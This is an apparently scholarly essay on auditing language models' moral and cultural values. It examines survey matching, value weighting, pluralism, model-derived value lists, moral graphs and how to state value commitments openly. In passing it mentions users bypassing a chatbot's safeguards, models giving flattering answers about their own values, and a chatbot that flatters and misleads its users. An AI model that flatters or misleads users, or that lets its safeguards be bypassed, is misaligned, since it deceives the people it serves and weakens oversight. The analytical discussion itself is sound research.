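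A middle position is still a position. In *Assessing LLMs for Moral Value Pluralism*, Benkler, Friedman and colleagues (2023) used a classifier to mark whether a text agreed or conflicted with statements from the World Values Survey. It marked "God is moderately important to me" as conflicting with both the statement that God is very important and the statement that God is irrelevant. They mention this as a complication for their method, but the labels seem right. A moderately religious person disagrees with both the devout and atheists, and so would a model that took the same view.

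The effect of weighting values equally depends on how the list is divided. Three of Schwartz's ten values belong to conservation and only two to self-transcendence, so a model that gave all ten the same weight would give conservation 30% of the total and self-transcendence 20%. It would also give status as much weight as the welfare of friends, which few people do. Equal weighting relies on much the same premise as the argument that a morality with more foundations is better. Auditors use a version of it whenever they report a straight-line distance on the cultural map, because the formula counts one unit of secularity as much as one unit of self-expression.

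Spizzirri follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin in thinking that values such as liberty and equality have no correct weights, because they have no common measure. A system can consider several goals at once, but when it acts it has to favour some over others. If Berlin is right, equal weights are no more neutral than any others. People face the same conflicts, but they often choose between liberty and equality for good reasons without using a formula. Berlin's view is therefore an objection to claiming to have found the right weights for a list of values, but not to choosing a priority in a particular case and explaining it.

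### Three ways to match a divided country

Even after choosing a country as the standard, a developer has to decide what it means to match it. Suppose a survey asks whether homosexuality is justifiable, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always), and that 60% of people answer 1 and 40% answer 10. The mean is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6

which nobody chose. The table compares four models with this country. The last column shows what share of a model's answers would have to change for them to be divided in the same way as the country's.

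| Model's answers | Gap between its mean and the country's | How often it gives the majority's answer | Share of answers that would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 0.4 | Never | 100% |
| Always 1 | 3.6 | Always | 40% |
| Always 10 | 5.4 | Never | 60% |
| 1 in 60% of cases, 10 in 40% | 0 | 60% of the time | 0% |

The model that always answers 5 scores almost perfectly on the first measure, although everyone in the country disagrees with it. A developer who matches a model to the mean has decided that a compromise is the best answer, even if neither side would accept it.

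A developer who matches the majority has decided that the majority's answer should count as the whole country's answer. The model then always answers 1, even if the country is split 51 to 49. If two people in every hundred then switched sides, the correct answer would jump from 1 to 10.

Matching the distribution gives each view a share of the answers in proportion to its support, which sounds fairer, but a user usually sees only one answer. If 60% of a country thinks gay relationships are wrong, a gay man who asks whether his relationship is wrong has a 60% chance of being told that it is. The model would represent the country accurately over many conversations, but that would not help him.

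Kim and colleagues call this distributional pluralism and list it as only one of three ways to build a model that respects different values. With Overton pluralism, a reply covers the whole range of reasonable answers, so every user in the divided country would read about both views. With steerable pluralism, the model adopts a particular perspective when someone asks it to. Either would probably serve the man better than a lottery. But someone still has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a view isn't reasonable just because 60% of people hold it.

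The choice of measure can also hide how divided a country is. *Multilingual != Multicultural* aims to compare distributions, but it uses only the share of affirmative answers. That share is 40% in the example, and it would also be 40% in a country where people barely disagreed, with 60% answering 5 and 40% answering 6.

### When a distance counts as a bias

In statistics, an estimate is biased if it tends to miss the true value in a particular direction. Calling a model's distance from a survey average "bias", as Tao and colleagues do, therefore treats the average as the true value.

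It is sometimes correct to call a model's departure from survey data "bias". Benkler and colleagues told an OpenAI model of the time to answer interview questions as, for example, a 40-year-old Japanese woman. They collected 56,400 answers for 188 combinations of age, nationality and sex, and compared some of them with survey data from eight countries. The model tended to portray people as more traditional than they were. Its error was largest for Japan (2.18), the Czech Republic (1.78) and Germany (1.45), and smallest for Venezuela (0.16). "Bias" is a fair description here because there are facts about what 40-year-old Japanese women think, and the model got them wrong.

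The word "bias" is harder to justify when nobody has asked the model to portray a particular population. *Multilingual != Multicultural* defines "US-centric bias" as a closer match with American values than with those of the countries where people natively speak the prompt's language. By this definition, five of the six models were biased in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. The prompts asked for the opinions of ten random people without naming a country. It is reasonable to assume that a question in Dutch is about Dutch people. But a reader who learns that a model is biased in Dutch will probably conclude that it should share Dutch values when it gives advice in Dutch, and the study didn't test that.

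Benkler and colleagues describe conflicting values as "equally valid" and ask who gets to decide between them. Equal validity doesn't justify national targets, even though a model that imposes one country's values on another would seem to treat them as superior. If two sets of values are equally valid, a model makes no mistake by holding either one. To object to the imposition, we need a different premise, such as that people shouldn't have to deal with a machine that holds values foreign to them.

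### Rights, dissent and change

The premise that a model should share the values of its user's country looks worst when a majority rejects a minority's rights. *Justice After Identity* (2026) points out that a model can reflect majority values while imposing serious burdens on minorities. It asks whether a model should represent average opinion, expert judgement, democratic consensus, fundamental rights or the interests of the most vulnerable. In the divided country, these standards would lead to different advice for a gay man who asks whether to leave his partner. If the developer has matched the model to the majority, it will tell him that his relationship is never justifiable, and an audit will record this as success. A larger or more recent survey wouldn't improve the advice.

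He may still need to know what the majority thinks, for example when deciding whether to tell his employer. Because most people disapprove, advice that assumed Dutch attitudes could put him in danger. But a model can warn him about local opinion without endorsing it.

If developers use rights to limit what majorities can demand, they will have to say which rights and where they come from. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) notes that early work on making models helpful and harmless often took a Western perspective. People may make the same complaint about a developer who overrules a local majority, and it deserves an answer, though in this example 40% of the country agree with the developer, so the dispute isn't simply between foreigners and locals.

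Dissent from a local norm is a problem even when nobody's rights are at stake. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) tested what models do when someone's preference conflicts with such a norm. In one example, a guest at a meal in India is supposed to wait for the host but would rather start while the food is hot. Five small open models and GPT-5.4-mini had to choose between following the culture and allowing the preference. Llama allowed the preference most often, followed by GPT-5.4-mini. Mistral almost always followed the culture, even when both people in the scenario wanted to ignore it.

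The models were more willing to allow preferences in Western and Latin American settings than in Asian and Middle Eastern ones. This may be prudent, if breaking a norm has worse consequences in some countries than in others. But a person in India who wants to depart from custom may get less support than an American who does. Because the test has only two options, it can't show whether a model is warning her about the consequences or siding with the custom.

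Borah and colleagues also asked people in five countries to judge their scenarios. People agreed with each other least about situations in their own culture. This is a problem for anyone who wants a model to adopt a country's view, because the people who knew each culture best were the most divided about when to follow it. The models could match the majority's choice, but they captured little of this disagreement. Their best correlation with the spread of people's answers was 0.24.

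What people want can also differ from what they think their culture expects. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* introduces Re3Culture, a dataset of the values and judgements of more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants described their own values and, separately, those they thought their community held. The two were similar but not the same. In nearly every culture, models portraying members of these communities came closer to the perceived community values than to people's own. A developer who used such portrayals as a target could enforce a norm that many people follow only because they think everyone else believes in it.

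Values can also change after the survey. Suppose developers match a model to the majority in the divided country, and seven years later 45% of people answer 1 and 55% answer 10. The model now gives everyone the minority's answer. A new survey would reveal the shift, but if people had taken the model's advice seriously, the model might have slowed that shift, so the new survey would partly measure the model's influence.

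A model that keeps matching public opinion must also follow it in directions the developer dislikes. If people in a country became more hostile to immigrants after a war, the model would have to become more hostile too. A developer who refused to allow this would be admitting that the country's opinion was never the real standard, and that they had matched it because the country's values seemed good.

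Spizzirri describes a kind of change that a new survey could miss. Suppose developers train an assistant to get users' consent, defined as explicit approval, before it does anything important. Over time, users come to trust the assistant so much that they approve things they would once have refused. It is then unclear whether their approval still amounts to consent, and a questionnaire written before such assistants existed wouldn't include a question about this. Developers would have to revise the questions as well as the answers. Spizzirri accepts that they can, and says the trap is fixing a specification permanently. For limited tools that people monitor, Spizzirri thinks even a fixed specification is often good enough.

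### Describing first and deciding later

An auditor can avoid these difficulties by refusing to set a target. *Measuring the Machine* defends this approach as "measurement before prescription". It introduces the World Values Benchmark, which turns survey questions into prompts and compares the spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's. The thesis leaves decisions about what ought to change to democratic debate and discussion between disciplines. It holds that many values are legitimate and that they can conflict without any common measure to settle the matter. It rejects both the view that one set of values is right for everyone and the view that all values are equally valid.

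One of its results shows why separating the two steps is useful. An early Google model's answers to a question about having homosexuals as neighbours were closest to those of people in Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those of people in the Netherlands. This is useful as a description, but if we treated each country's answers as the target for its own users, we would have to conclude that the model needed more work for Dutch users than for Russian ones, which a gay Russian could reasonably dispute.

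The description can depend on how someone summarises the models' answers. The Google models in the thesis resembled Americans on individual questions about subjects such as abortion and religion, but on the cultural map they were closer to countries such as Spain and Luxembourg. The first result might start a debate about American influence, while the second might not start any debate.

This defence works as long as people treat the results as a description. It doesn't tell them which values are legitimate, and a comparison of distributions treats hostility to gay neighbours like any other attitude. Including that hostility is right for a description, because leaving it out would misrepresent the country, but it would be wrong for a target. The defence also depends on the debate taking place. The best-known audit of the cultural map left no time for it, because Tao and colleagues measured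 the distances and recommended a way to reduce them in the same paper.

### The case for a cultural target

*The Culture Within* (2026) compared the answers of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with documented norms in 75 countries. When the prompt gave no relevant evidence, the models' open-ended answers matched the norms of five English-speaking countries between 21.8 and 26.3 percentage points better than those of the other 70. The gap was still at least 20 points when the prompt included information about values, but fell to between 5.8 and 7.3 points when it also named the country. The gap nearly closed when the prompt gave both the country and the correct norm.

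The models were also 8 to 16.6 points more likely to resist a false norm in a prompt when the norm was about an English-speaking country. Users elsewhere therefore have to supply context that Americans and Australians don't, and the models are less likely to correct them if they get that context wrong.

This is strong evidence that developers can't stay neutral by leaving a model alone, because some users already get answers that suit them better. It doesn't follow that national averages should replace the present defaults. Much of the problem could be the model's ignorance of local customs. If someone in Seoul asks how to greet her new boss, she needs to know what people do in Korea, whether or not she likes the custom. The model can tell her this without sharing Korean views on abortion.

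Self-determination is a more ambitious reason for a cultural target. *Multilingual != Multicultural* points out that many of the companies behind these models are headquartered in Silicon Valley, and that a narrow group makes decisions affecting millions of users. People elsewhere have good reason to want a say. But self-determination normally means people deciding together, through institutions they can influence, and answering a survey isn't that kind of decision. A respondent who thinks homosexuality is never justifiable may still want chatbots to be kind to gay users, or to avoid the subject.

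The same argument applies within a country. If Californians shouldn't decide for Indonesians, then the Indonesian majority needs some justification for deciding for a religious minority there, or for a single user. It may have one on questions of law and public policy, because everybody has to live under the same rules, but a private conversation with a chatbot doesn't require the whole country to agree.

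Developers might also argue that users want cultural alignment. In a survey run alongside Re3Culture in the same four countries, more than 80% of respondents called cultural alignment at least "somewhat necessary", and most said better alignment would make them more willing to use models for matters involving values. However, "somewhat necessary" is a weak demand, and the questions appear to come from the study's screening questionnaire, so respondents may have been unusually interested in the subject.

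It is also unclear what they were asking for. Those who avoided using models for such matters complained about cultural mismatch, but also about unreliability and the lack of personal context. Someone who wants more personal context wants a model that knows more about them, which may not agree with their compatriots. The researchers also looked at existing conversations about values and controversial topics, in which users had chosen between answers and commented on their choice. Only 11.4% of the comments mentioned agreement with the user's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. These comments don't suggest that agreement was the main thing users wanted, though people may enjoy it without noticing or saying so.

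The researchers propose something more modest than a national target. They would use information about a community as a "revisable prior", a starting assumption that should give way to whatever values a user expresses. This treats the community's values as a guess, without giving them authority over the user. It therefore handles dissent well, at least when users express it.

The guess may not be very good, though. Participants in Re3Culture filled in Schwartz's questionnaire and also ranked the values that mattered to them in particular situations. Their questionnaire answers predicted which of two values they would rank higher only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A language model had to translate the situational values into Schwartz's ten, which may have added errors. But if people's own answers predict their rankings this poorly, their country's average will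 usually do even worse.

### Which objections a better target could meet

Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, object to using survey statistics to test cultural alignment. They criticise one earlier approach that compares models with groups of respondents by class, education, age and gender, and another that uses Hofstede's dimensions. They argue that what people regard as their culture usually has little to do with such divisions. In Portugal, for example, people love fado regardless of education. They also argue that survey matching implies that a model can fit at most one culture.

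The fado example is a good reason not to call a table of average opinions a culture. But an auditor could accept this and call it "opinions" instead, because the averages would still show what people think about abortion or obedience. The alternative that Branco and colleagues propose tests factual knowledge rather than opinions. Nine Portuguese undergraduates wrote questions that anyone who grew up in Portugal should be able to answer, and a separate team checked them, leaving 327. The guidelines explicitly reject the question of who is right about legalising abortion. A model could therefore get full marks and still give advice that most Portuguese people would hate.

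Their second argument works against a model that gives everyone the same answers, but not against one that adapts its answers when it has the user's location. In their own results, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 36% of the questions correctly with no context and 78% when told to assume a Portuguese one. Branco and colleagues think such help inflates the score, because people don't normally state their country before asking a question. That is a fair criticism of the model's defaults, but the higher score also shows that, given the context, the model could answer many of the questions it otherwise got wrong.

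Several other objections also apply only to a carelessly set target. A developer can repeat the survey every few years, report the spread of opinion along with the mean, and let users overrule the average. *Multilingual != Multicultural* concludes that the national level may be too simple, in which case the developer can study groups within each country. On Schwartz's questionnaire, the Re3Culture researchers found that demographic groups within a culture differed by 0.306 on average, compared with 0.354 between cultures. With only about 150 to 200 people in each country, some of the difference between groups could be chance, but a larger sample would show whether it is.

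The developer can also set different priorities for different subjects. In situations about law and rights, participants gave more weight to conformity than to self-direction (0.201 compared with 0.153). In situations about their own life choices, they gave self-direction about three times as much weight as conformity (0.361 compared with 0.115). A single ranking for a whole country would therefore be wrong for one of these two subjects.

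None of this helps the gay man in the divided country. Even with a perfect survey, repeated every week and broken down by age, region and religion, the answer he got from a model that matched the majority would still be that his relationship is never justifiable. A model that matched his age group might give a kinder answer, but only if that group held kinder views. A developer who thinks the man deserves better whichever group the model matches can't accept that matching a population is enough to make a model's answer right.

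That shows popularity can't be a complete standard, but it doesn't rule out every use of survey data. A developer could use national figures to guess what a new user means, to explain local customs, or to warn someone how others are likely to react. These uses assume only that people are better off with accurate information about where they live. The developer would need a separate argument, probably about rights, to decide when a model should stop following the majority, because the survey that produced the 60% figure can't settle that question.

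## Ways to audit values with the commitments stated

An auditor can't avoid value judgements, but she can handle them more openly by stating them in her report, taking her list of values from what models write instead of from a theory about people, comparing several frameworks, or choosing a moral standard and defending it. All of these help, though each still requires some value judgement elsewhere in the audit.

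### Three rules, applied to one audit

Alexandrova proposes three rules for researchers who make mixed claims, which are empirical claims whose terms presuppose a value judgement. Researchers should make the judgement explicit, check whether the finding would still hold if people judged differently, and, if it wouldn't, let the people affected help choose the definition.

Stating a value commitment can be as easy as adding a sentence to the methods section, such as "we assume that well-being is a favourable balance of positive over negative emotions". It is harder when researchers have no definition to state. Some measure child well-being with an index of infant mortality, vaccination, school attendance and a few other statistics. They don't claim that these things are what child well-being is, but they never say what it is. Alexandrova counts this as a failure. Auditors who report on "cultural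 alignment" without saying what would be good about it have much the same problem.

The table applies her first rule to Tao and colleagues' audit of OpenAI models. The left column paraphrases their findings.

| Finding in the audit's terms | The same finding with its commitments stated |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o was closest to Finland (0.20) and Andorra (0.21). | No change. |
| GPT-4o's cultural bias for Jordan was 4.10. | GPT-4o's answers were 4.10 units from the Jordanian average on ten questions that Inglehart and Welzel use to study modernisation. |
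| Naming the country reduced GPT-4o's bias for 71% of countries. | Naming the country brought GPT-4o's answers closer to the survey average for 71% of countries. This is an improvement only if a model should answer as people there do on average. |
| The cultural map is an established method. | Political scientists often use the map to compare countries. Its creators regard movement towards self-expression as human development, and critics doubt that countries' scores are comparable. |

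The numbers are the same in both columns. The main changes are to the words "bias" and "reduced", which suggest that a shorter distance is better.

Alexandrova's example of a finding that fails the second rule is Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton's 2010 report that a high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. Whether economic growth makes people better off then depends on which of the two counts as well-being. In Tao and colleagues' audit, people with very different values could agree that GPT-4o answered the ten questions more like Finns than like Jordanians, but they couldn't all agree that naming the country is a remedy. Naming it cut GPT-4o's distance from Jordan to 0.36, which is progress for someone who thinks a chatbot should share its user's national values, but not for someone who thinks a gay man in Amman should get the same answer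 as one in Helsinki.

The third rule therefore applies, and Alexandrova's model for it is a British consultation. Between 2010 and 2012, the Office for National Statistics published a proposed list of measures of national well-being and asked the public whether it was complete and properly balanced. The final measure includes happiness, life satisfaction, life expectancy and education. The office settled the experts' disputes largely by including as many items as it practically could. This leaves open which items matter more when two of them move in opposite directions.

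Alexandrova would add moderated discussions between scholars, the researchers who do the measuring, the officials who use the results, and a representative sample of the people affected. She admits that these are expensive and may not work. They would be even harder for a chatbot with users in a hundred countries. But an auditor could start small, by asking groups of Jordanians, including religious minorities and gay people, what they would want a chatbot to say, which the ten questions on the map don't cover.

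### Letting models supply the list

If Schwartz's values or the moral foundations don't suit a chatbot, an auditor could look for the values that models themselves express. Biedma, Yi and colleagues made an early attempt, called ValueLex, in *Beyond Human Norms* (2024). They ran more than 30 models with various settings, such as the amount of randomness, and treated each of the 525 combinations of model and settings as a separate respondent. They then asked 15 questions, such as "Name the values that inform your responses." The answers contained 43,884 words, which the researchers reduced to 197 distinct value terms. They grouped terms that tended to occur together, regrouped them by meaning, and had GPT-4 name the groups. The three resulting dimensions were competence (accuracy, efficiency), character (empathy, kindness) and integrity (fairness, transparency).

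Eight of the 15 questions reminded the model that it was a language model. After this reminder, a model will probably list accuracy before courage. Biedma and colleagues also tested models that had not yet been trained to act as assistants. These produced 564 distinct terms, in four groups that resembled the two main oppositions in Schwartz's circle. So what the paper calls the unique values of language models may be largely what companies train their assistants to say they value.

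The names GPT-4 chose also make one end of every dimension sound better than the other. Few people, for example, would want a chatbot with less integrity. Biedma and colleagues accept this judgement when they describe higher scores as "better value conformity" and write that GPT-4 "undervalues Character".

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, objected that models, like people, give incomplete or flattering answers when someone asks directly about their values. Their own method has five steps:

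1. One model breaks text that other models have written into short statements that express values.
2. Another model names the value behind each statement. Together with the terms from ValueLex, this gave 1,183 distinct values.
3. The researchers remove duplicates and less common terms, which left 123.
4. They ask 33 models one advice-seeking question for each value, under 21 different instructions, and a model scores the answers.
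5. They use principal component analysis to group values whose scores rise and fall together.

This produced five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. Using scores on these factors, a simple classifier identified the safer of two models 87% of the time, compared with 74% using Schwartz's ten values and 81% using his four larger groups. The five factors also scored higher than Schwartz's values on the CFI, a measure of fit, but their score of 0.68 was still far from the ideal of 1.

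Schwartz's theory also re-entered through the instructions, since 20 of the 21 told the model to hold one of its values. Ye and colleagues argue that this can't bias the structure, because making a model favour power doesn't determine how power relates to self-direction. But the instructions came from a study by Rozen and colleagues, in which naming one value also shifted the values next to and opposite it on Schwartz's circle, so the correlations must partly reflect the instructions. The risk-taking factor correlates at −0.78 with Schwartz's security and at 0.60 with his self-direction, which looks a lot like his opposition between conservation and openness to change.

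The researchers also had to choose the number of factors. Their plot suggested five or six, and they kept five because the scores were more reliable. The names they chose for the factors matter more. Creativity, autonomy and freedom of speech all count towards "risk-taking", while tradition and conformity count against it. Ye and colleagues report that risk-taking undermines safety. This claim mixes description with a value judgement, because somebody had to judge which answers were unsafe. They then use people's choices between pairs of answers to calculate an alignment target, in which risk-taking is set to −1, the lowest possible value. Going by the factor's contents, a developer who used this target would be training a model against free speech and autonomy, but the name makes this easy to miss. Self-competence is set to its maximum, although Ye and colleagues find that it undermines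 safety too.

To check whether the list was complete, Ye and colleagues applied it to 512 real conversations and found an average of 47.6 of the 123 values in each. They take this as a sign of good coverage, but it may also mean that the labelling model finds values almost everywhere.

### Values in real conversations

In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, studied what a chatbot tells its actual users, which no questionnaire can show. They took 700,000 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude had to make a subjective judgement. Most involved Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now out of date. To protect users' privacy, Claude models read the conversations and named each value they found in one to four words. The team grouped the resulting 3,307 values with a clustering algorithm and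 edited the cluster names by hand. The five largest clusters are practical, epistemic (about knowledge), social, protective and personal values.

Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9% and transparency in 17.4%. Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0%, often when someone wanted harmful content. Other values depended on the subject. "Healthy boundaries" was typical of relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" of discussions of controversial events. To find such links, the team compared how often a value and a subject occurred together (O) with how often they would by chance (E):

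r = (O − E) ÷ √(E × (1 − p_value) × (1 − p_subject))

Each p is the value's or the subject's share of the total, and the team treated any r above 4.33 as significant. A value can have a high r with a subject and still be rare in conversations about it. Suppose 3,000 of 300,000 conversations are about relationships, and 3,000 mention healthy boundaries. If the two were unrelated, about 30 would do both. If 150 do, r is about 22, although 95% of the conversations about relationships don't mention healthy boundaries.

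The team's instructions to the labelling model also shaped the results. The model had to look for places where the AI "endorses the user's values and helps the user achieve them". Under that definition, an assistant that does its job will score highly on helpfulness. The team counted both stated and implied values for Claude but only stated ones for users, again for privacy, which helps to explain why Claude showed 4.0 values per conversation and users only 1.48. Human reviewers judged 98.8% of the labels to be accurate, but an accurate label can still reflect a value judgement. For example, a Southland father whose daughter has just read Claude's advice might call "healthy boundaries" coldness.

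Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be predisposed to find helpfulness in Claude. They also used the method to find rare values such as "dominance", which pointed to users who might have bypassed Claude's safeguards. A score on Schwartz's circle is unlikely to provide that practical benefit.

A list drawn from a model's own output is much worse at showing which values the model leaves out. "Filial piety" is one of many rare values on Anthropic's list. It could be rare because users seldom bring up their duties to their parents, or because Claude seldom mentions those duties when they do. A questionnaire written by someone who cares about filial piety would at least include a question about it. These lists are therefore better as a supplement to human frameworks than as a replacement.

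### When several frameworks agree

An auditor who doesn't trust any single framework could use several and see whether they agree. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, drew on Schwartz's values, moral foundations theory, and Curry's theory of morality as cooperation. They wrote 140 moral statements and asked 35 people in 22 countries to sort them into nine columns from lowest to highest priority. Each column had a fixed size, with eight statements in each end column and 28 in the middle one, so nobody could rate everything highly. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked the same statements ten times at each of two randomness settings.

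The people fell into three main viewpoints, which the researchers named empathic protection, civic decency, and liberty and accountability. To compare each model with the people, the researchers calculated which statements tended to move up or down together across the people, did the same across the model's ten attempts, and correlated the two patterns. The highest correlation was 0.176, for DeepSeek-V3.

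This comparison seems flawed. The human pattern comes from disagreements between people, while a model's pattern comes from random variation between its own attempts. Two Qwen models gave almost identical rankings every time and so got no score, however closely their priorities might have matched people's. A simpler check compared each model's average ranking with the three human viewpoints, and the best match was still only 0.332. But when the researchers reworded the instructions for GPT-5.1, its average rankings correlated with each other at only 0.10 and 0.30, depending on the randomness setting. Ranking 140 statements at once may be a poor way to find out what a model prioritises.

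The study by Zheng and colleagues also doesn't test whether the frameworks agree. The researchers gave each statement one main label from Schwartz's theory, then added labels from the other two frameworks where those fitted. If a model ranks first a statement about helping injured strangers, that one choice could raise its scores for both universalism and care. An auditor who reported this as agreement between two theories would be counting the same answer twice.

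Even with separate questionnaires, agreement between frameworks is weaker evidence if they tend to miss the same faults. Suppose three frameworks each have a 20% chance of missing a serious fault in a chatbot. All three will miss it 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) if their misses are independent, but 20% of the time if they always miss it together. Honesty, for example, has no score of its own among Schwartz's ten values, the moral foundations or Curry's seven kinds of cooperation, so a chatbot that flatters and misleads its users could do well on all three.

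Choosing frameworks that differ on the point in dispute would be more useful. An auditor who doubts that purity is a moral concern can compare a profile that includes it with Curry's list, which doesn't. If the verdict on the chatbot changes, she has found a judgement that she needs to defend.

### Standards that are openly moral

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that most tests of AI morality answer only half of the question. What they call the value problem is to predict how a population π would judge a moral question q, or

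P(j | q, π)

where j is a possible judgement. The norm problem starts from a moral theory T instead of a population. The model has to reach a judgement on q and give a justification that validly derives it from T's principles and the relevant facts.

A model can solve either problem without the other. In the divided country from the previous section, a model solves the value problem if it predicts that 60% of people will say homosexuality is never justifiable. Suppose T says that adults may choose their own partners if they harm nobody. A model then solves the norm problem if it concludes that a gay man's relationship is permissible and can show why.

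Kierans and colleagues mainly criticise the use of moral foundations theory to test moral reasoning. A high score for care shows that someone treats harm as important. But a utilitarian would add up the harm to everyone, while a follower of Kant would refuse to use one person as a mere means, even to prevent greater harm to others. Both could score high on care and still reach opposite verdicts. One benchmark the paper criticises, the LLM Ethics Benchmark, defines moral reasoning as applying principles but scores models on their pattern of moral foundations. Of the nine representative benchmarks the paper reviews, none combined a shared vocabulary for moral principles, an examination of the reasoning, and a test of whether a model notices what is morally relevant.

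Kierans and colleagues want experts to build datasets that set out what each moral theory implies in particular cases. This would stop auditors from treating a popular answer as a correct one, but somebody still has to choose the theory. Under a theory on which sex is only for having children, a model can reason perfectly and still tell a gay man that his relationship is wrong. The theories Kierans and colleagues list, such as consequentialism, virtue ethics and contractualism, are also the usual ones in Western philosophy departments, so a Confucian or a Muslim jurist could object to the selection, much as Southlanders object to the four statements about freedom.

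*What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposes the moral graph, which is meant to let ordinary people set the standard. A chatbot interviews people about a specific situation, such as how an AI should respond to a woman who is considering an abortion. It asks what they think is important to pay attention to in that situation and writes up the answer as a value. Participants then compare pairs of values and say whether someone who moved from the first to the second would have become wiser. When enough of them agree, an arrow goes from the first value to the second. The values that gain the most support this way become the standard for that situation.

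They tried this with 500 Americans and three divisive questions. About 89% felt the process represented them well, and about as many thought the final graph was fair, even if others hadn't judged their value the wisest. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), they and other researchers argue for applying similarly detailed accounts of values to institutions as well as AI systems.

Like the cultural map, the moral graph has a direction, but this direction comes from the participants' judgements and anyone can see it. The graph also avoids averaging, so nobody has to accept a compromise that no participant wanted. But the method assumes that people can recognise wisdom in a value they don't hold, and it relies on a language model to put their values into words. If the interviewer turns "she should obey God" into "she should reflect on her deepest commitments", a devout participant may approve the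 wording without noticing that it no longer mentions God or obedience.

### Who may write the standard

One objection to openly stated moral standards is that nobody has the authority to write them. A national survey at least counts everyone in its sample equally. No company, panel of philosophers or group of 500 Americans has any special right to decide what a chatbot should tell a woman in Jordan.

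One reply is that someone chose the hidden standards too. Inglehart and Welzel chose the ten questions behind their cultural map, and Jordanians had no more say in that than they would have in a moral graph made in America. With an open standard, they can at least see what they would be rejecting. This is a good reason to prefer openness, but it doesn't give anyone the authority to set a standard for others.

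Alexandrova replies that a definition reached through a fair procedure, in which everyone concerned has had a chance to discuss it, deserves some trust even from people who would have preferred another. She limits this to people who have been heard and whose views are "admissible in a democracy", so somebody must still decide which views those are. Her British example also had a government that answers to voters. A chatbot's users around the world share no such institution, and people who took part in a procedure and approve of it can't consent for those who didn't take part.

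The objection is also much stronger against using a standard as a target than against using it in an audit. An auditor who writes "by this standard, the chatbot gives too little weight to honesty" needs a good argument but not anyone's permission, because readers can disagree and ignore her. A company that trains its model to meet the standard affects all its users, and a government that made the standard compulsory would affect other companies' products too.

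### A worked disclosure

Suppose the auditor who reported that a chatbot was biased towards Northland decides to start again. She asks the chatbot about the four duties as well as the four freedoms, and interviews some grown children in Southland, whose average score for freedom turns out to be 2.6. Her new report could include this statement:

> We asked about four freedoms that grown children might have and four duties they might owe their parents, because users often ask this chatbot about leaving home and caring for relatives. We did not ask about religion or inheritance, and other questions might give other results. On freedoms, the chatbot is 0.2 points from Northland's average and 1.6 from Southland's. On duties, it is 1.8 from Northland's and 0.4 from Southland's. A higher score means only that someone agrees with more of the statements. We do not assume that either end of a scale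 is better, or that the chatbot should be closer to either country. The national averages come from one adult per household, usually a parent. In Southland, 35% of these adults agreed with all four freedoms and 65% with none, so none of them scored near the average. The grown children we interviewed there averaged 2.6 on freedoms, which is 0.4 from the chatbot. Some researchers think Southlanders value freedom less because they are poorer, and others think it is because families own land jointly. We did not test either theory, and neither would show that Southlanders are mistaken.

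The statement has four paragraphs, covering selection, direction, unit and explanation in that order. It takes up less than a page, and most of it is facts the auditor needed to know anyway. It also gives her critics something specific to dispute. A Southland mother who thinks religion matters more than who pays for a parent's care can ask the auditor to add religion, and they can both see whether the result changes.
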